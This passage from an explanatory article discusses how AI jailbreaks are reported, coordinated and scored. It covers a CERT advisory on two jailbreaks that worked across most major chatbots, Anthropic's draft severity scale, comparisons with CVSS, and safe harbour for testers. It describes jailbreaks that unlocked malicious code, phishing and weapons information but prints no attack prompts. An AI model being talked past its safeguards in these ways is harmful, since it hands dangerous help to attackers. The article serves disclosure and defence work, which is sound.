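Anthropic's cyber programme has much looser rules. Testers may report the same jailbreak to other companies and may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference comes from outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the programme after the government's action over Fable 5. The timing supports them, but another possible reason is that a published recipe for a biological weapon could do more lasting damage than a published cyber jailbreak. That would justify keeping the harmful answers secret, but not the existence of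 a jailbreak that Anthropic has already fixed.

The two authors also write that testers outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to report jailbreaks involving biological and other weapons. That seems too strong for Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for reporting universal jailbreaks on biological threats.

### One report, seven developers

A neutral coordinator can send one report to every affected company. The CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done this for software flaws since 1988. Its public note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211) covers two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' models with almost identical wording. David Kuzsmar reported one and Jacob Liddle the other.

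The note lists eight services as affected by Kuzsmar's jailbreak: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. Liddle's affected all but Meta AI. The harmful outputs could include malicious code, phishing emails and information about weapons. The center rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own, but thought the risk was higher because so many services had the same weakness.

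The center notified five developers on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X, for Grok, on 8 April. It published its note on 25 April, so most developers had 50 days to respond, but X had only 17. Microsoft's Copilot is among the affected services, but the note does not show whether or when the center contacted Microsoft.

Only DeepSeek's reply is on record. The report included text that appeared to be the model's "internal parameters" and system prompt. DeepSeek replied on 27 March that the model had hallucinated both, so nothing had leaked. It therefore considered the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural flaw, and said it would keep improving the model's protections.

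DeepSeek may well be right about the supposed leak. A model reads its system prompt as text and can repeat it, but it can't read its billions of numerical parameters this way, and models readily invent plausible technical details. DeepSeek could prove its claim about the system prompt by showing the real one to the center in confidence. An outsider could compare the text from several separate conversations, since a real system prompt should come out nearly the same each time and an invented one will probably vary.

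But DeepSeek more or less conceded that someone had got past its safeguards when its reply called this a traditional jailbreak. The note still gives DeepSeek's status for Kuzsmar's jailbreak as "Not Affected", although its description lists DeepSeek among the affected services, so the status alone is misleading.

The center lists the status of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X as "Unknown" and records no statement from them. Elsewhere, the note reports that "various affected vendors" sent statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. Some companies may have replied informally, or the center may not have updated their entries. The note doesn't identify which services were fixed, so a user of Claude or ChatGPT couldn't have learned from it whether the jailbreaks still worked.

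### Anthropic's severity scale

Developers need to rank jailbreaks because they can't block them all. In June 2026, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev proved that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. The proof does not establish how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much harm they can do.

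In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS). A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low | Scores high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
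| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

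Capability gain depends on how much the output helps someone who already knows about hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the user has to be at prompting language models. Low-quality output lowers the capability gain score. For example, if a model lists 50 supposed flaws and only two are real, an attacker still needs an expert to pick them out.

The scorer adds up the four scores, and the total determines one of five levels, from CJS-0, which Anthropic also calls "informational", through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how public or easy it is.

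Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", which helps explain both the addition and the exception. Suppose each point on any axis makes a jailbreak $k$ times as dangerous. A jailbreak with scores $g$, $b$, $w$ and $d$ then has a danger of

$$k^g \times k^b \times k^w \times k^d = k^{\,g+b+w+d}$$

so adding the scores is the same as multiplying the dangers. A score of zero multiplies the danger by $k^0 = 1$, which leaves it unchanged. Without the exception, a famous and effortless jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still get a high total.

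The calculated level is a floor. A scorer may raise it if the calculation seems to underestimate the danger, but may never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The jailbreak has produced something severe by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to fix it soon.
- It is much more dangerous in combination with another unfixed problem.

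The first of these corrects a weakness of adding scores. A secret technique that finds one catastrophic flaw gets no points for breadth or discoverability, so it could score lower overall than a public trick that helps attackers slightly with many tasks.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a harmless SQL injection demonstration taken from common tutorials is CJS-0.

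### The same output at different dates

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time, so the date can change a rating. In Anthropic's example, a model finding the Log4Shell flaw today is rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects it, but essentially the same behavior in 2021 would be rated more severe.

Every rating needs a date and a list of the tools the scorer used for comparison. A rating from July may be too high by December if several new models can do the same task without a jailbreak.

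The rule also creates a problem for responsible testers. To demonstrate a jailbreak safely, they will probably choose a flaw that is already public, because finding a new one in real software could put people at risk. But other tools can find the public flaw too, so the demonstration shows no capability gain and the jailbreak may score zero, even if the same technique would unlock something far more dangerous. Amazon's Fable 5 finding had this weakness. Developers can avoid underrating such a jailbreak by trying the technique on harder targets before scoring the report.

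The discoverability axis also has a gap, because a technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, apparently even when other people could find it quickly. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Keeping the method secret wouldn't stop another skilled team from spending six hours on the same model. The axis would be more useful if it measured only how hard the technique is to find.

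### How the scale compares with CVSS

Anthropic modelled its draft on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. The basic CVSS score depends on how an attacker can reach the flaw, what access they need and how much damage they can do. Cursor's sandbox flaw scored 9.8, and would have done so even if every other code editor had the same flaw. On Anthropic's scale, however, a jailbreak's score drops to zero if other public models offer attackers the same help.

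Resilient Cyber warns against repeating the mistakes that companies and governments made with CVSS. For years, US federal agencies used CVSS scores to set repair deadlines, although the basic score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is reachable from outside. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced that policy with a decision method that considers such questions. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will use a given flaw in the next 30 days. For jailbreaks, the evidence for such an estimate would mostly be in the developers' logs.

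Resilient Cyber also points out that the damage depends on where the model is running. The same jailbreak is a much bigger problem in an agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. Anthropic's axes don't capture this difference, so each company that uses a model would have to adjust the rating for itself, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't bother. (The author helped to found AIVSS, another scoring system for AI flaws, and suggests it as the natural home for a jailbreak scale.)

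CNAS instead proposes rating a jailbreak's universality, the danger of what it unlocks, how far it has spread, and its "depth", meaning whether it works for a single answer, a whole conversation or a long task by an agent. Depth would be a useful addition for coding agents, because a jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer may fail halfway through a long attack.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the Mozilla security team that also tests coding agents, gives a higher score to a jailbreak that works on more models. The jailbreaks in VU#667211 would score well because they worked on seven or eight services. They might score zero on Anthropic's scale if the answers they unlocked were available elsewhere. Both ratings would be reasonable, since 0DIN measures how widespread the weakness is and Anthropic measures what an attacker gains from it.

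Other companies have begun to take up the idea. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system that grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Those criteria overlap heavily with Anthropic's. The forum's members include OpenAI, which Quartz (2026) didn't name among the companies helping Anthropic with its draft. Published ratings of real jailbreaks from several developers, with their reasons, would be a stronger sign of adoption.

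### Who should do the scoring?

Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to score a successful jailbreak low. The raise-only rule offers limited protection, because a developer can still pick low scores for the four axes before adding them up. Capability gain matters most, since a zero on that axis overrides everything else. Testers have the opposite incentive, because a severe finding earns them a bigger bounty and more attention.

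Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let developers keep scoring reports for now, using a public rubric and allowing appeals to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and published statistics would include the case. Later, an independent clearing house would receive and score reports, warn every affected company at once and publish how long each repair took, while developers would pay the bounties.

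CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations, test it on many companies' models and decide how serious it is. They could test models that outsiders can't access. But the government has interests of its own, and in June it restricted Fable 5 without publishing its evidence.

A clearing house seems better for routine reports, as long as developers can't withdraw funding when they dislike a score. It could check capability gain without much special access, but it would need the jailbreak itself and a version of the model from before the fix to judge breadth.

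The scorer doesn't have to be the organisation that maintains the scale. Resilient Cyber would prefer the scale to be maintained by an established standards group such as OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, so that companies whose models are being rated don't control the rules.

### Legal protection for testers

Testing for jailbreaks usually means asking a model for things that its developer's terms forbid, so a tester could lose their account or, in principle, face legal action. Companies can reduce this risk with a safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow certain rules.

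In its public bug bounty, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against testers who act in good faith and follow the rules. Testers must avoid harming users or keeping their data, exploit a flaw no further than they need to prove it, and make no threats. Anthropic alone decides whether someone acted in good faith. Because the rules exclude jailbreaks, it is unclear whether the promise protects people who test for them. The promise also doesn't cover legal action by others or guarantee that testers will keep their accounts.

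The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and other researchers, proposed a broader system with three main parts: standard reports with rules of conduct for testers, disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of AI flaw and include a safe harbour, and a shared way to send reports to everyone affected.

Developers and researchers have since put parts of this into practice. The FLARE-AI project provided the shared channel in July 2026 by releasing an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. But a coordinator can't make developers answer the reports it delivers, as VU#667211 showed. Anthropic's cyber programme partly meets the second aim because anyone can use it without an NDA, but it covers only one model and one kind of harm. The main thing still missing is a safe harbour that clearly includes jailbreak testing.

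### Five kinds of reply

Developers' replies to testers mostly fall into five types, and each calls for different evidence:

| Reply | Example | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted and fixed | Cursor's repair of its sandbox flaw | The same attack, and variations on it, tried on the old and new versions |
| Origin disputed | Anthropic's answer to Pliny's screenshots | Complete conversations, matched to the developer's logs by someone both sides trust |
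| Severity disputed | Anthropic's answer to Amazon's report | The same task given to other models and tools, followed by harder tasks |
| Out of scope | Google's exclusion of jailbreaks | A published rule, and a test of whether the flaw can harm someone who hasn't accepted the risk |
| No answer | SpaceXAI's response to a jailbreak report | Proof of the date of the report, and repeated tests afterwards |

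Some replies belong to more than one type. DeepSeek disputed the source of the supposed system prompt and the seriousness of the finding, but not the jailbreak itself. Cursor had already changed its product when it closed Manifold's report as having no security impact. A company's changes to its product can be better evidence than the label it puts on a report.

A fix can also fail later. The Claude Code flaw that Sonar reported in April 2026 was back by June. Developers can guard against this by rerunning the original attack on every new version.

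"Out of scope" is a decision about what a company will take responsibility for, and it isn't evidence that a flaw is harmless. Cursor at first rejected Cato's report of the sandbox flaw as out of scope. A tester who gets this answer can ask which rule applies and whether another channel accepts the report.

When a developer doesn't reply to a report, it is hard to know why. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated response. The safety team may have been too small or disorganised to reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest another reason, citing legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company may avoid recording a risk because someone could later use the record to sue it for negligence.

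If the jailbreak stops working a few weeks later, the developer may have read the report and fixed the problem without saying so, or an unrelated update may have blocked the jailbreak. A tester who repeats the attack daily can narrow down when it stopped working, but only the developer knows why.
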